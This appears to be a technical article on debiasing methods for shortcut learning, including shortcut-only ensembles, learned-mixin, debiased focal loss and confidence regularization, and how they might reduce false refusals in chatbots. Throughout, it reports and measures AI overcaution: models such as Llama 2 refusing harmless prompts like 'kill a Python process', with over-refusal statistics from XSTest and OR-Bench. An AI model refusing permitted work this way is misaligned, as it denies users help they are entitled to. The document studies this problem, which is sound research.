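# Debiasing Methods for Shortcut Learning and Their Use Against False Refusals: Shortcut-Only Ensembles, Example Reweighting and Group Robust Optimization

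## How refusal training can learn the wrong cue

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine learning model relies on a cue that predicts the right answer in its training data but does not determine it. Researchers have studied it mostly in classifiers, which assign one of a few labels to an input, and have developed training methods to counter it, called debiasing methods. A related failure appears in the large language models behind chatbots. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests, and some then also decline harmless requests that use the same vocabulary.

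### A false refusal and an inference error

In 2023, the largest chat version of Llama 2, an openly available language model from Meta, refused to answer the question "Where can I buy a can of coke?" on the grounds that the request was harmful and illegal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses the exchange to illustrate "exaggerated safety". "Coke" can mean cocaine, but "a can of" shows that the question is about the soft drink. Declining a harmless request is called a false refusal, or over-refusal.

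The older error comes from natural language inference (NLI), a standard task that tests whether a model understands how two sentences relate. Given a premise, the model labels a hypothesis as entailment if it is definitely true, contradiction if it is definitely not true, and neutral if it might be true. For example, the premise "The museum stays closed on Mondays" entails the hypothesis "Nobody can visit the museum on a Monday." A model that has learned to connect "nobody" with contradiction will label this pair a contradiction, and it could do so without reading the premise. On MultiNLI, a large NLI dataset, ordinary models tend to do worst on neutral pairs that contain a negation word, according to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020).

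Negation is linked to contradiction in the main NLI datasets because of how the data was collected. Crowd workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and negating a sentence is a quick way to contradict it. To measure how much such habits reveal about the label, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It found the right label for 67% of the test pairs in SNLI, the earlier of the two main datasets, and for about 53% in MultiNLI, where always guessing the most common label scores roughly 35%. The best of three full NLI models that they retrained scored 93.4% on the SNLI test pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest.

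Some negations are much stronger cues than others. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) found that 58.4% of SNLI pairs with a negation are contradictions, compared with 33.3% by chance. For the phrase "nobody is", *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports 100%.

None of these training examples is wrong. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the problem to the distribution of examples, and they warn that deleting the easy ones may not help. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mainly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it becomes a new cue for those labels.

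### The same mechanism in refusal training

A developer usually starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text, and adapts it by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example prompts with written target responses. Harmless prompts come with helpful answers and harmful prompts come with refusals. For a prompt $x$ and a target response made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training minimizes

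$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

so the model learns to give high probability to each token of the target, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Nothing in this expression depends on why a prompt deserves a refusal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, argue that verbs such as "kill", "destroy" and "attack" occur mostly beside refusals in such data, and that the model therefore learns to go straight from the verb to the refusal.

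Röttger and colleagues had proposed much the same explanation, which they called lexical overfitting. They could not test it because Meta and Mistral, whose models they examined, had not published details of their training data. Wang and colleagues provide some indirect support from measurements of attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the earlier words of a text, in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. In most layers, the model gave less attention to the nouns in harmless prompts with harmful-sounding words (the "process" in "kill a background process") than to the nouns in plainly safe or plainly unsafe prompts. However, strengthening the attention to nouns did not by itself cure the refusals, so the weak attention may be a symptom rather than a cause.

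A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine the right answer, such as the word "nobody" for the label "contradiction." A trigger is a word or phrase in a prompt that a model has learned to associate with refusing, whether or not the request is harmful. A borderline prompt is a harmless prompt that looks harmful on the surface, such as "how do I kill a Python process?" A group is the set of training examples that share one combination of label and shortcut. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divide MultiNLI into six groups, one for each pairing of the three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word. The groups vary widely in size, and only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples are entailments with a negation word.

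### Measuring false refusals

XSTest, Röttger and colleagues' test suite, contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The safe prompts fall into ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech ("kill time"), and violent verbs with harmless targets ("kill weeds"). The unsafe prompts are minimal edits of the safe ones. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person".

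The unsafe prompts matter because, without them, a model that answers everything would get a perfect score. In the study, Mistral's 7B instruction model fully refused only 0.8% of the safe prompts, but it also fully complied with 64% of the unsafe ones. Llama 2 with Meta's original system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, partially refused another 21.6%, and complied with no unsafe prompt. A false refusal rate therefore means little without the rate of unsafe compliance, which is answering requests the model should have refused.

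When Röttger and colleagues removed Llama 2's system prompt, full refusals of safe prompts fell from 38% to 14%, although the model's weights had not changed. Some false refusals therefore reflect a general level of caution that a developer can adjust, rather than a learned shortcut. A method that only removes learned cues may not reduce these refusals.

XSTest is now dated. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-3-70b already answered nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts properly. To build a larger benchmark automatically, the researchers had one language model write harmful requests and rewrite them into harmless ones, then had three others vote on whether the results were really harmless. OR-Bench has 80,000 such prompts, a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts to check for unsafe compliance. The hard subset includes only prompts that several leading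 models had refused, so a high refusal rate on it does not show how often a model refuses safe requests in ordinary use. The vote is also imperfect, so a few of the "false" refusals are probably correct. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89. Most of the safer models also refused more safe prompts, so a remedy is only useful if it lowers one error without raising the other.

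### A toy dataset

An invented dataset of 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, makes the mechanism easy to check by hand. The rule under study is "refuse if the trigger is present, otherwise answer."

| Group | Prompts | Result of the rule | Loss per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with trigger | 450 | correct refusal | 0.02 |
| Harmful, without trigger | 50 | unsafe compliance | 2.38 |
| Harmless, with trigger | 10 | false refusal | 3.83 |
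| Harmless, without trigger | 490 | correct answer | 0.10 |

Refusing exactly when the trigger appears is right on 450 + 490 = 940 of the 1,000 prompts, or 94%. Harmful prompts make up 450 of the 460 with the trigger (97.8%) and 50 of the 540 without it (9.3%). These proportions are deliberately more extreme than the 58.4% for negation in SNLI, and closer to those for single phrases such as "nobody is". They are not an estimate of any company's data.

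The rule's failures are easy to overlook. It falsely refuses only 10 of the 500 harmless prompts (2%), yet it refuses every harmless prompt that contains the trigger. When Cui and colleagues looked for test material, they found that random samples of natural prompts yield very few refusals, since the problem occurs mostly in borderline cases. Average accuracy also barely reflects these failures, but worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a model does worst, is zero for this rule.

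### Why training settles for the trigger

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over all $n$ examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

SFT is ERM with the loss summed over the tokens of a response. For the toy dataset, we can treat refusing as a yes-or-no decision and define the loss as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right decision. A model that always assigns 50% to each decision has an average loss of 0.693. A model that uses only the trigger does best when its probabilities match the frequencies above, 97.8% and 9.3%. The last column of the table shows its losses, which average 0.215, so using this one word removes 69% of the loss.

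Only 60 examples contradict the rule. Getting all of them right would add six percentage points of accuracy, and getting the ten false refusals right would add one. Those ten contribute 0.038 to the average loss, about a twentieth of the model's initial loss, so training pushes the model only weakly to learn more than the rule.

A large neural network can keep relying on a shortcut and still fit the training examples that contradict it by memorizing them. Results from Sagawa and colleagues are consistent with this. They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI with ERM, and the model classified at least 99.9% of every group correctly on the training data, including the rare groups. On new data, its accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group.

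Simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple decision rules before complex ones, makes matters worse. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. One experiment used a simple feature that could predict the label 95% of the time and many complex features that could each predict it perfectly. Small networks trained on only the complex features reached 100% on test data, but those trained on all the features used only the simple one and stopped at about 95%. The data were synthetic, but the arrangement is close to that of the toy dataset, where the simple rule gives 94% and reading the whole prompt would give 100%.

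Gradient starvation is an account of how this happens during training. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) developed the theory. With the loss above, each example pushes on the model in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer. At the start, each of the 450 harmful prompts with a trigger pushes with a force of 0.5. Once the model has learned the trigger, that force falls to 0.022. Many of these prompts also contain real evidence of harm, such as a human target, but the model already handles them correctly, so they supply hardly any signal for learning that evidence. The ten harmless prompts with a trigger each push the other way with a force of 0.978. Both groups' forces total 9.8, so the weight on the trigger stays where it is.

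The Mila group proved a version of this for very wide networks with two labels and two interacting features. In that setting, making the stronger feature even stronger lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. In a small demonstration, penalizing large network outputs got the network to use the neglected feature, while longer training and common safeguards against overfitting did not.

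In theory, more data of the same kind should eventually help. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats a learner as a compressor that minimizes the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the labels given the model. The first quantity is fixed for a given model and the second grows with the number of examples, so a learner abandons a shortcut when a more complex model saves more bits on the labels than it takes to describe the added complexity. The paper's experiments with colored images of handwritten digits followed the predicted pattern. By the same calculation, the trigger rule uses about 310 more bits to describe the labels in the toy dataset than a model that always predicts the right answer with certainty. An ideal compressor would drop the rule only if the better model took fewer than 310 extra bits to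 describe. With 10,000 prompts in the same proportions, that limit would be 3,100 bits.

Marty and colleagues point out that how hard a rule is to describe depends on what the learner has already learned, and a language model trained on a large part of the internet has learned what a Python process is. The right rule may therefore be much simpler for it than for the small networks in these experiments, which would weaken the case for simplicity bias in refusal training. Still, the Llama 2 model that refused the question about a can of coke had 70 billion parameters, and Röttger and colleagues observed more exaggerated safety in it than in a Mistral model a tenth of its size.

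Researchers on NLI and on toxicity detection, the automatic flagging of abusive text, developed remedies for shortcut learning that don't require larger datasets. They trained classifiers alongside a second model that could use only the shortcut, softened the training targets on examples that the shortcut already explained, gave extra weight to examples that contradicted it, or minimized the loss of the worst group instead of the average. Most of these remedies require someone to know what the shortcut is, or at least which examples contradict it, and researchers designed them for models that output a single label. A chatbot writes its refusal one token at a time, which raises the question of whether refusal training could use the same remedies.

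## Training in an ensemble with a shortcut-only model

One way to keep a model from learning a shortcut is to first train a small model that receives only the shortcut cue as input. Researchers then train the main model in an ensemble with the small one, combining their outputs to make each training prediction. The small model already captures what the cue can predict, so the training loss falls little if the main model learns the cue too. After training, researchers discard the small model and use the main model alone.

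### The procedure

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, tested this idea on language and vision datasets. Their method requires the shortcut to be known in advance. They first train the shortcut-only model, which most papers call the bias-only model, on only the features that carry the shortcut, such as a hypothesis without its premise. They then freeze its parameters. For each example, the frozen model gives a probability $b_c$ to every label $c$.

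The main model sees the whole input and gives its own probabilities $p_c$. The ensemble, meaning the two models working together, predicts

$$\hat p = \text{softmax}(\log p + \log b).$$

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the ensemble multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to sum to one. Geoffrey Hinton had proposed this kind of combination under the name product of experts, and Clark and colleagues call their version bias product. The training loss is $-\log \hat p_y$, where $y$ is the right label, and only the main model changes in response to it. If $m_c$ is the main model's raw score for label $c$, the gradient of the loss is

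$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m_c} = \hat p_c - \mathbf{1}[c = y],$$

where the last term is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. Ordinary training has the same expression with $p_c$ in place of $\hat p_c$. The only difference is that each example now pushes on the main model according to how wrong the ensemble is, rather than how wrong the main model is.

### The toy dataset again

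In the toy dataset of 1,000 prompts, a shortcut-only model that sees only whether the trigger is present learns to refuse with a probability of 97.8% when the trigger is present and 9.3% when it is absent. If the main model starts at 50% on every prompt, the ensemble's probabilities equal those of the shortcut-only model, and the pushes on the main model are as follows.

| Group | Prompts | Push per prompt, ordinary training | Push per prompt, ensemble |
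|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with trigger | 450 | 0.5 | 0.022 |
| Harmful, without trigger | 50 | 0.5 | 0.907 |
| Harmless, with trigger | 10 | 0.5 | 0.978 |
| Harmless, without trigger | 490 | 0.5 | 0.093 |

At the start of ordinary training, the 450 harmful prompts with a trigger contribute a total gradient of 225 toward refusal, and the ten harmless ones contribute 5 against it. In the ensemble, each group contributes 9.8, so the gradients cancel and training does not push the main model to associate the trigger with refusing. An ordinary model reaches the same balance only after it has learned the trigger.

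If the main model copied the trigger rule at full strength, the total loss on the 460 prompts with a trigger would fall by about 271 in ordinary training. In the ensemble, the total loss on those prompts would rise by about 28, because the two models together would be far too confident about refusing the ten harmless prompts.

The table also shows a weakness of the ensemble. For the ensemble to answer a harmless prompt with a trigger, the main model must give answering a probability above 97.8%. But the ensemble will also refuse a harmful prompt with a trigger even when the main model gives answering a probability as high as 97%. Training therefore does very little to make the main model refuse such prompts, though it must refuse them on its own once the shortcut-only model is removed. Clark and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that the main model has less need to solve examples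 the shortcut already explains, which effectively shrinks the training data. In refusal training, this could lead the model to comply with harmful requests.

### The assumption behind the multiplication

Clark and colleagues justify multiplying the probabilities with a short derivation. They split an input $x$ into the shortcut $x^b$ and everything else, $x^{-b}$. Then

$$p(c \mid x) \;\propto\; p(c \mid x^{-b})\, p(x^b \mid c, x^{-b}) \;=\; p(c \mid x^{-b})\, p(x^b \mid c) \;\propto\; p(c \mid x^{-b})\, \frac{p(c \mid x^b)}{p(c)}.$$

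Both proportionality signs come from Bayes' rule. The equals sign assumes conditional independence, meaning that among examples with the same label, the shortcut is unrelated to the rest of the input. If this holds and the shortcut-only model supplies $p(c \mid x^b)$, the main model must learn $p(c \mid x^{-b})$, the prediction from everything except the shortcut, to complete the product. That model usually can't be trained directly because there is no way to remove the shortcut from the text.

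The formula for bias product leaves out division by the class prior $p(c)$, which is how common each label is in the training data. Clark and colleagues dropped it partly because the three labels in MultiNLI are equally common, and because they wanted to remove the influence of common answers in their image task anyway. When the labels are not equally common, the main model compensates by learning $p(c \mid x^{-b})/p(c)$, so it behaves as if every label were equally likely beforehand.

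Half of the toy prompts are harmful, so the omission has no effect there. If only 10% of the training prompts were harmful, the omission would multiply the main model's odds of refusing by nine. If the other evidence made a prompt 20% likely to be harmful, the main model would refuse it with probability 69%. A developer could avoid this by dividing the shortcut-only model's probabilities by the label frequencies before combining them.

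Conditional independence is probably false for refusal data. Harmful prompts with the word "kill" usually name a person, while harmful prompts without it may be about drugs or fraud. So even among harmful prompts, the trigger word is correlated with the rest of the prompt.

To see what happens when the assumption fails, Clark and colleagues added artificial shortcuts to MultiNLI and trained a recurrent network, an older type of language model, on the altered data. In the Indicator test, they put a token at the start of each hypothesis that matched the right label 80% of the time. In the Excluder test, the token matched only 3% of the time, so it usually ruled out one of the three labels. In the Dependent test, they also put a token at the end. When the end token was "0", the start token was right 90% of the time. When it was "1", as in 20% of the examples, the start token was random. The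 shortcut-only model saw only the start of the hypothesis, while the main model could see both ends. In the test data, the start token was always random.

Bias product over-corrected in the Dependent test. An end token of "1" was a sign that the shortcut-only model was likely to be wrong, so the main model learned to subtract that model's prediction from the ensemble. It continued to do this after training, when the shortcut-only model had been removed. As a result, it gave the label that the shortcut indicated an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give 33%. A refusal model could make a similar mistake. If programming vocabulary usually means that "kill" is harmless, the main model might learn to strongly favor answering whenever a prompt mentions code, and continue to do so after the shortcut-only model is removed.

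### Learned-mixin

To address this, Clark and colleagues let the main model decide how far to trust the shortcut on each example. Their learned-mixin ensemble predicts

$$\hat p = \text{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x) \log b\big), \qquad g(x) = \log\!\big(1 + e^{w \cdot h(x)}\big),$$

where $h(x)$ is the main model's last hidden layer and $w$ is a vector that it learns with its other parameters. The function $g$ is always positive, so the ensemble can ignore the shortcut but cannot reverse it. When $g(x) = 1$, the result is bias product. In the Dependent test, $g$ went to zero on the examples with a random shortcut and averaged 1.91 on the others, and the main model gave 34.5% to the label that the shortcut indicated.

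| Training | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 69.4 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Reweighting | 75.4 | 70.4 | 69.8 |
| Bias product | 76.3 | 77.3 | 71.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 76.8 | 77.9 | 75.8 |
| Random tokens in the training data | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

The figures are accuracies in percent on test data where the shortcut is useless, and the last row gives the network's accuracy when it has never seen a useful shortcut. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by one minus the probability that the shortcut-only model gives to the right label. It did poorly on the Excluder test because that probability was about 50% for nearly every example, which made the weights almost uniform.

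The freedom that $g$ provides is also a loophole, since the main model can learn the shortcut itself and set $g$ to zero, which turns the ensemble back into ordinary training. Clark and colleagues therefore add an entropy penalty to the loss,

$$R = \lambda\, H\big(\text{softmax}(g(x) \log b)\big),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. An even distribution costs more, so the shortcut-only model has to contribute something. The penalty made a large difference on a reading comprehension test whose designers had added misleading sentences that resemble the question. Without it, $g$ averaged 0.13 and the score was no better than with ordinary training (42.3 compared with 42.5). With it, $g$ averaged 5.16 and the score rose to 51.8, although the score on ordinary questions fell from 80.6 to 75.9.

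Clark and colleagues obtained these gains after using test set results to choose the strength of the penalty, because they had no separate data with a similar change in the shortcut. The values they chose ranged from 0.005 to 2.0 across datasets, so a developer who does not already have a good test of the failure would have little idea which value to use.

### Results on HANS

The most common test for these methods in NLI is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen built in 2019. It targets word overlap, a different shortcut from negation. Models trained on MultiNLI tend to predict entailment when the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. HANS has 30,000 pairs like this, and in half of them the premise does not entail the hypothesis, so a model that always predicts entailment scores 50%. In some pairs, the hypothesis rearranges the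 premise's words, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". In others, it is a run of adjacent words from the premise ("The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced") or a complete clause ("The lawyers resigned, or the artist slept" and "The artist slept").

Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier as the shortcut-only model. Its only inputs are measures of overlap, such as the share of the hypothesis words that appear in the premise. They fine-tuned BERT as the main model and averaged the results over eight runs. The last two columns below give the average accuracy across the three types of pair.

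| Training | MultiNLI | HANS | HANS, entailed pairs | HANS, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 84.2 | 62.4 | 98.4 | 26.4 |
| Bias product | 83.0 | 67.9 | 64.7 | 71.2 |
| Reweighting | 83.5 | 69.2 | 77.7 | 60.6 |
| Learned-mixin | 84.3 | 64.0 | 98.1 | 29.9 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 84.0 | 66.2 | 96.1 | 36.2 |

Simple reweighting did better than every ensemble on this dataset, though it was relatively ineffective on the others. Learned-mixin, the best method on the synthetic data, barely improved on ordinary training. The differences between methods were small compared with the variation between runs, with bias product scoring between 60.6% and 71.5% and ordinary training between 58.0% and 66.0%.

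The last two columns matter more for refusals than the overall score does. Bias product raised accuracy by 45 points on the pairs that contradict the shortcut and lowered it by 34 points on the pairs that agree with it. Entailed pairs with high overlap correspond to harmful prompts that contain a trigger, so the equivalent result in a chatbot would be far fewer false refusals and far more unsafe compliance. Accuracy on MultiNLI fell by only 1.3 points, so a test on ordinary data would hardly have revealed the damage.

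HANS is also a favorable test, because the shortcut-only model's features come from the same heuristics that HANS checks. The results show what the method can do when the researcher knows exactly which shortcut will fail.

### Residual fitting and debiased focal loss

He, Zha and Wang (2019) independently arrived at the same ensemble in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. They use residual fitting, in which a second model learns to correct a first model's errors. They train a shortcut-only model, fix its parameters, and then train the main model so that the sum of the two models' scores predicts the label. With the usual classification loss, this is identical to bias product.

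Their analysis rewrites the loss on one example, up to a constant, as

$$-\log p_y + \log \sum_{c} b_c\, p_c.$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss. The sum on the right is large when both models put their probability on the same label, so training penalizes the main model for matching the shortcut-only model's predictions. If the shortcut-only model gives the correct label a probability of 1, the two terms cancel and the example has no effect on training. If it gives every label the same probability, the sum is constant and the example trains the main model as it would under the ordinary loss.

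Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, train both models at the same time, which saves a stage. They block the shortcut-only model's loss from changing any parameters that the two models share, since otherwise the main model would learn the shortcut through them. They also propose debiased focal loss, which does not combine the predictions at all. It uses the shortcut-only model's probability for the right label to scale the main model's ordinary loss:

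$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(1 - b_{y_i}\big)^{\gamma} \log p_{y_i}.$$

In debiased focal loss, $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary training and $\gamma = 1$ gives the reweighting baseline of Clark and colleagues. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used $\gamma = 2$ in most experiments. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 61.9% with ordinary training to 66.3% with product of experts and 69.3% with debiased focal loss, while its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by less than a point. Choosing $\gamma = 3$ after looking at HANS results raised HANS accuracy to 72.0% but lowered MultiNLI accuracy by 1.8 points.

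With a stronger shortcut, the same setting could do harm. In the toy dataset, $\gamma = 1$ gives the 450 harmful prompts with a trigger and the ten harmless ones the same total weight. With $\gamma = 2$, the ten harmless prompts get 45 times the total weight of the harmful ones, and the trigger becomes evidence in favor of answering. The right value of $\gamma$ depends on how strong the shortcut is, which a developer would have to measure.

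Debiasing may also leave the shortcut inside the model. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reimplemented several of these methods, including debiased focal loss, and concluded that they make bias more accessible.

### How much the shortcut-only model should know

This approach depends on the shortcut-only model capturing the shortcut and little else. He et al. compared three versions of this model on SNLI. A BERT model given only the hypothesis classified 61.8% of the test pairs correctly. A model using handcrafted features such as word overlap and negation reached 76.7%, and a bag-of-words model, which is given the words of both sentences but not their order, reached 81.2%.

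A model that is right 81% of the time has learned much more than a shortcut, and debiasing against it greatly reduced accuracy. With BERT as the main model, accuracy on SNLI fell from 90.8% to 84.7%, but only to 89.8% when the shortcut-only model saw just the hypothesis. With a weaker main model that also ignores word order, it fell from 85.3% to 62.6%. He et al. suggest that these main models discarded useful information, since a sentence's meaning depends heavily on its words. Debiasing against trigger words carries the same risk, because words like "kill" are real evidence of harm as well as misleading cues.

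In another experiment, He and colleagues added a cue to the hypothesis that revealed the label. When 90% of the training examples contained the cue, ordinary models lost about 20 points of accuracy on test data where the cue was random. The debiased models lost at most about five points, even though the shortcut-only model saw the whole hypothesis and was not told where the cue was. However, when the cue revealed the label in every training example, the shortcut-only model was always right and the main model received no gradient. They conclude that such a case requires more data. By the same reasoning, an ensemble could not help a refusal model whose training data contained no harmless prompts with a trigger.

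Debiased models still did poorly on negation, the shortcut that hypothesis-only models capture best. One of He and colleagues' stress tests ends each hypothesis with an irrelevant phrase such as "false is not true". On entailed pairs, an ordinary BERT model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 2.4 out of 100, and the best debiased version reached 17.9. He and colleagues suspect that the added phrases also confuse models in other ways.

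The most recent test on SNLI has the opposite problem, a shortcut-only model that appears to have learned too little. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports that debiasing lowered accuracy only from 89.3% to 89.1%, while the main model's agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. But the paper's results table gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 45.8%, and its text gives 57.7%. A simple classifier that Gururangan and colleagues trained on hypotheses in 2018 reached 67%. If the lower figure is correct, the hypothesis-only model missed much of the shortcut it was meant to capture. A perfect NLI model would then agree with it on the 45.8% of pairs it got right, so the initial agreement of 49.9% left little to remove.

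Mathew's method divides each example's loss by a power of the hypothesis-only model's highest probability, whichever label that probability belongs to, so it is not a product of experts, despite its name. An example on which the hypothesis-only model is confidently wrong therefore loses as much weight as one on which it is confidently right. In the toy dataset, all 460 prompts with a trigger would get the same weight, and the ten harmless ones would remain as outnumbered as before. The paper also labels its comparison of debiasing strengths as simulated, and is weak evidence for or against ensembles.

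### Shortcuts that nobody has named

In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) removed the need to know the shortcut in advance. They replaced the shortcut-only model with a weak learner, which sees the full input but is too small to learn the task well. They expected a small model to pick up the simplest cues first, much as in the experiments on simplicity bias. Their weak learner, TinyBERT, has 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million for the main model, and reached 67% accuracy on MultiNLI.

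To find out what the small model had learned, researchers examined 1,000 training examples on which it was confident and wrong. It had predicted contradiction on 46% of them, and nearly all of those had a negation word in the hypothesis. It had predicted entailment on another 51%, mostly when the two sentences shared many words. The small model had learned both shortcuts that earlier researchers had identified by hand.

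Training BERT in a product of experts with this model raised accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS from 26.7% to 56.4%. Accuracy on the entailed half fell from 98.1% to 81.1%, and on MultiNLI from 84.5% to 81.4%. Adding the main model's ordinary loss to the ensemble loss recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the non-entailed half then reached only 41.4%. No combination kept both the full gain on the non-entailed half and the accuracy elsewhere. On the hard part of the MultiNLI test set, where a hypothesis-only classifier fails, scores stayed within a point of those from ordinary training.

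Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, argue that a weak learner with three labels is not biased enough. Its probabilities must sum to one, so lowering the probability of one label raises the others, and it can assign high probability to a label even when no shortcut explains the example. They train a separate yes-or-no classifier, called a bias expert, for each label and have it concentrate on the examples of that label that are easy for a weak learner. The main model then trains in a product of experts with all the bias experts. It scored 72.6% on HANS and 82.7% on MultiNLI, compared with 67.9% and 83.3% for the combined loss of Sanh and colleagues.

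Refusing or answering is already a yes-or-no decision, so much of this gain might not carry over. When Jeon and colleagues kept the three-label objective but emphasized the easy examples, the model scored only 68.5% on HANS. Their smallest improvement over earlier methods, 0.7 points, came on a two-label task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They also warn that the method raises accuracy on the minority of examples by lowering it on the majority, which could increase errors for the majority in uses such as toxicity classification.

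### Several shortcuts at once

Removing one shortcut does not make a model robust to others. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that BERT models debiased against hypothesis-only cues scored 60.4% on HANS, slightly below ordinary BERT's 61.9%. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested the methods of Clark and colleagues on a wider range of challenge sets. Bias product against word overlap raised BERT's score on HANS from 63.8% to 71.0%, confirming the original result. But it lowered the score on five other challenge sets, including from 73.9% to 70.1% on pairs chosen to mislead a model that relies on patterns in the hypothesis.

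The evidence for multiplying in several shortcut-only models is mixed. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues combined a hypothesis-only model with a word-overlap model. The debiased model scored 68.0% on HANS and 78.6% on hard MultiNLI pairs, gains of 6.2 and 1.1 points over ordinary training. Liu and colleagues added a model that sees only sentence lengths, and their three-way product scored 61.5% on HANS, lower than with no debiasing. The length model may be the cause, since debiasing against it alone reduced the score to 59.5%.

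Liu and colleagues got better results by debiasing three main models, one for each shortcut, and combining their predictions. The combined model scored 72.5% on HANS and 84.5% on MultiNLI, and at least matched ordinary BERT on nearly all of the other challenge sets. Some of the improvement may come from using three models, which often helps even without debiasing. All three must also run for every prediction, which adds much more computation for a large chatbot than for a classifier the size of BERT.

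## Softening the targets of examples the shortcut explains

Training a model in an ensemble with a shortcut-only model usually raises its score on challenge sets, which are built so that the shortcut fails, but lowers its score on ordinary data. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) attributes the drop to the examples that the shortcut already explains, which have little effect on the main model during training. When the researchers put the shortcut-only model back into a trained product of experts, accuracy on MultiNLI returned to normal, but the model again failed on HANS, a challenge set.

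Confidence regularization keeps every example in training at full weight and changes the target instead. If the shortcut-only model already gets an example right, the main model learns to be less certain about it.

### The procedure

The method starts with a shortcut-only model, as an ensemble does. For each training example, $\beta$ is the probability that this model gives to the correct label. Researchers then train a teacher on the full dataset in the ordinary way and record the probability $t_j$ that it gives to each label $j$. They raise these probabilities to the power $1-\beta$ and rescale them to sum to one:

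$$s_j = \frac{t_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_k t_k^{\,1-\beta}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_j s_j \log p_j.$$

A new model, the student, learns to match the targets $s_j$ with its own probabilities $p_j$. Training a student on a teacher's probabilities is called distillation, or self-distillation when the two models have the same architecture, as they do here. The target equals the teacher's probabilities when $\beta$ is 0 and approaches an even split between the labels as $\beta$ approaches 1. The method has no settings to tune, which helps because most challenge sets come without separate data for tuning.

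With two labels, the formula raises the teacher's odds to the power $1-\beta$. In the toy dataset of 1,000 prompts, suppose the teacher refuses a harmful prompt containing the trigger with probability 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. The shortcut-only model also refuses it, with $\beta = 0.978$. Since $99^{0.022}$ is about 1.11, the target for refusing falls to about 0.53. For a harmless prompt with the trigger, $\beta$ is only 0.022. If the teacher answers it with probability 0.90, the odds of answering go from 9 to $9^{0.978}$, or about 8.6, and the target stays at about 0.90.

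| Group | Prompts | $\beta$ | Teacher, right decision | Target, right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with trigger | 450 | 0.978 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Harmful, without trigger | 50 | 0.093 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Harmless, with trigger | 10 | 0.022 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Harmless, without trigger | 490 | 0.907 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

With the softened targets, a student that could see only the trigger would minimize its loss by refusing 52% of the prompts that contain it and 44% of those that don't, compared with 97.8% and 9.3% under the original labels. The trigger is now almost useless for lowering the loss, so the student has to use the rest of the prompt.

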